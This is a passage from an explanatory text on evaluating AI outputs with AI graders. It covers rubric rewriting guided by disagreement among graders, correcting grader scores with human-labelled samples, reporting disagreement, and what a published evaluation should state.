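In *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026), Han and Kim tested rewriting disputed criteria instead. They used disagreements among AI graders to find unclear criteria, and used human grades only to check the result. They fixed their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation began.

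The five graders were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They worked on three collections with existing human grades: news summaries from SummEval, HealthBench answers, and replies in conversations from a dataset called USR. The experiment took 129,770 requests and had four main steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 split the SummEval and USR rubrics into narrow criteria. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria stayed as they were.
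2. The five graders applied every criterion to a fifth of the material. For each criterion, the researchers counted how often pairs of graders gave different verdicts.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the most disputed criteria after reading the graders' reasons and the answers that had divided them. Where possible, the researchers added examples that all five graders had passed or failed.
4. The graders scored the remaining material with the original and the revised rubrics.

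Agreement might improve after step 3 because of the careful editing or the added examples, rather than because the edited criteria were the disputed ones. To test this, the researchers made a control rubric by having the same model, with the same instructions, edit an equal number of criteria picked at random from those the procedure had not selected. If both rubrics improved agreement equally, finding the disputed criteria would have added nothing.

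| Collection | Agreement among graders, revised minus original | Agreement among graders, revised minus control | Agreement with people, revised minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The first two columns show changes in Krippendorff's alpha. The last column uses Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's rho for USR, so its rows can't be compared with each other. Han and Kim counted a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero.

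On SummEval, the graders' alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, while random edits left it almost unchanged at 0.572. This suggests that disagreement among graders was a good way to identify the criteria they read differently. But their agreement with experts did not detectably improve. The 95% interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss is possible but a large gain is unlikely.

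This is probably because the model that rewrote the criteria had no way to determine which reading the physicians intended. Suppose some graders think "warns about bleeding" requires the word "serious" and others don't. A rewrite that drops the requirement will make the graders agree, but if the physicians considered it essential, they will agree on the wrong verdict.

The control rubric came slightly closer to the human grades than the revised one on all three collections. The differences were small and every interval included zero, so they aren't evidence that random edits are better. Still, the result shows why an evaluator who chose between the two SummEval rubrics only by how much graders agreed with each other could pick the wrong one.

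The procedure's effect did not meet the preset standard on either HealthBench or USR. On HealthBench, the procedure changed only 5 of 34 criteria, covering 15% of the cases, and none of the five came with examples. A larger effect on those cases would be hard to see in the total. Changing the grader's instructions had a larger effect on HealthBench. The official instructions gave a macro F1 0.062 lower than the researchers' own version, although this comparison was exploratory.

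Han and Kim's result is strong evidence against using agreement among AI graders as the only goal, but it has limits. Three of the five graders were Claude models, and so was the model that rewrote the criteria. That model rewrote each criterion only once. The human grades were also noisy, which makes small improvements hard to detect. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find ambiguous criteria, then consulting human grades or the original instructions to people to decide what each one should mean.

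This result is consistent with the improvement on JudgmentBench, because Chen and colleagues removed criteria that were hard to judge, while Han and Kim kept such criteria and had to decide what they meant.

### Correcting scores with a human sample

After grading, an evaluator can use a sample of human verdicts to correct an AI grader's average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to do this for yes-or-no verdicts. People and the AI grader both judge the sample, which gives two rates: the share of good answers that the grader passes (sensitivity) and the share of bad answers that it fails (specificity). The correction is:

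**corrected score = (raw score + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose the grader passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If half of a model's answers are good, the grader passes 45% + 15% = 60% of them. The formula gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50, the true share of good answers. If another model has a raw score of 66%, its corrected score is 60%, so the raw gap of 6 percentage points understates the real gap of 10.

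The corrected score is only as precise as the estimates of the two rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human labels give a 95% interval less than 10 points wide, but that interval is unusually narrow because the corrected score is zero and the interval can't extend below it. With the 60% raw score above and 100 labels for each kind of answer, their formula gives an interval about 18 points wide, however many answers the AI grades. Having people grade 200 randomly chosen answers without the AI would give an interval about 14 points wide. If the AI graded 95% of both good and bad answers correctly, the corrected score's interval would be about 7 points wide, narrower than with human grading alone.

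Measuring how often the grader passes good answers and fails bad ones just once, then using those two rates for every model, saves money but can reverse a comparison, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Suppose that 50% of Model A's answers and 45% of Model B's are good, and that the grader passes 90% of the good answers from each. B's bad answers are more persuasive, so the grader fails only 50% of them, compared with 70% of A's. The raw scores are then 60% for A and 68% for B. Correcting both with A's rates gives 50% and 63%, which widens B's false lead. Correcting B's score with B's own rates gives the true figure of 45%.

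In a test with known answers, Fiedler found that a grader's accuracy can differ between the models it grades. He measured accuracy with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 means the grader can't tell good answers from bad. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 when grading one model's answers and 0.09 when grading another's. Using the same correction for both models there identified the wrong one as better, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and treating all the results cautiously if J is low.

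These corrections also assume that the human verdicts are right. If a single strict physician labels the sample, the corrected score will reflect that physician's strictness. Several people should therefore judge at least part of the sample, and the evaluator should report how they settled disagreements.

### Reporting disagreement and testing other rubrics

An average score can hide a disagreement that readers need to know about. Scores of 1 and 5 have the same average as two scores of 3, but only the first pair is a reason to check further. The rubric may be ambiguous, the question may lack context that the evaluator could supply, or the graders may want different things.

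Han and Kim report disagreement between repeated runs of one grader, between graders from the same company, and between companies. On SummEval's original rubric, GPT-6 Luna's scores differed in 24.6% of repeated comparisons and Claude Haiku 4.5's in only 2.2%. Repeating the grading is therefore worthwhile with GPT-6 Luna but would reveal little with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Rankings can show uncertainty too. Chen and colleagues put neighbouring systems in the same tier when the difference between them isn't statistically significant. In their financial tests, 15 systems formed only four tiers on one kind of task and six on the other, so ranking them from 1 to 15 would have implied much finer distinctions.

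Significance tests don't account for the choice of rubric or grader, so an evaluator should also repeat the analysis with other defensible choices, such as a second expert's criteria, another range of weights or a grader from a different company. The evaluator should make these choices before seeing the scores, because knowing the scores would make it easy to select rubrics that favour a particular model.

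In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of three research tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both ranked Google's tool first, OpenAI's second and xAI's third. Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant with Claude as the grader (0.692 to 0.620) but not with Gemini (0.810 to 0.771). The evidence for xAI's last place is therefore firmer than the evidence for Google's lead. If a result depends on the weights, the evaluator can publish it with the trade-off rule that produced it.

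The way a program reads an AI grader's score can change the result. If a model asked for a score from 1 to 5 gives a 60% probability to 4 and 40% to 3, the program can record the most likely score, 4, or the average, 3.6. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), a method for combining AI graders, using both kinds of score instead of only the most likely one raised the average rank correlation from 0.26 to 0.37.

### What a published result should state

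- **Rubric:** the full text, including examples, who wrote it, and whether anyone changed it after seeing the answers.
- **Weights:** the points for each criterion, any vetoes or minimum scores, and how the evaluator counted negative totals and "cannot assess" verdicts.
- **Grader:** the exact model and version, its instructions and settings, the score range, how a program extracted the score, and how many times the grader ran.
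- **Agreement per criterion:** percent agreement, a chance-corrected measure and the share of answers that passed, both among AI graders and between them and people.
- **Human graders:** how many there were, their expertise, how the evaluator recruited them, what instructions they had, how often they disagreed, and which answers they graded.
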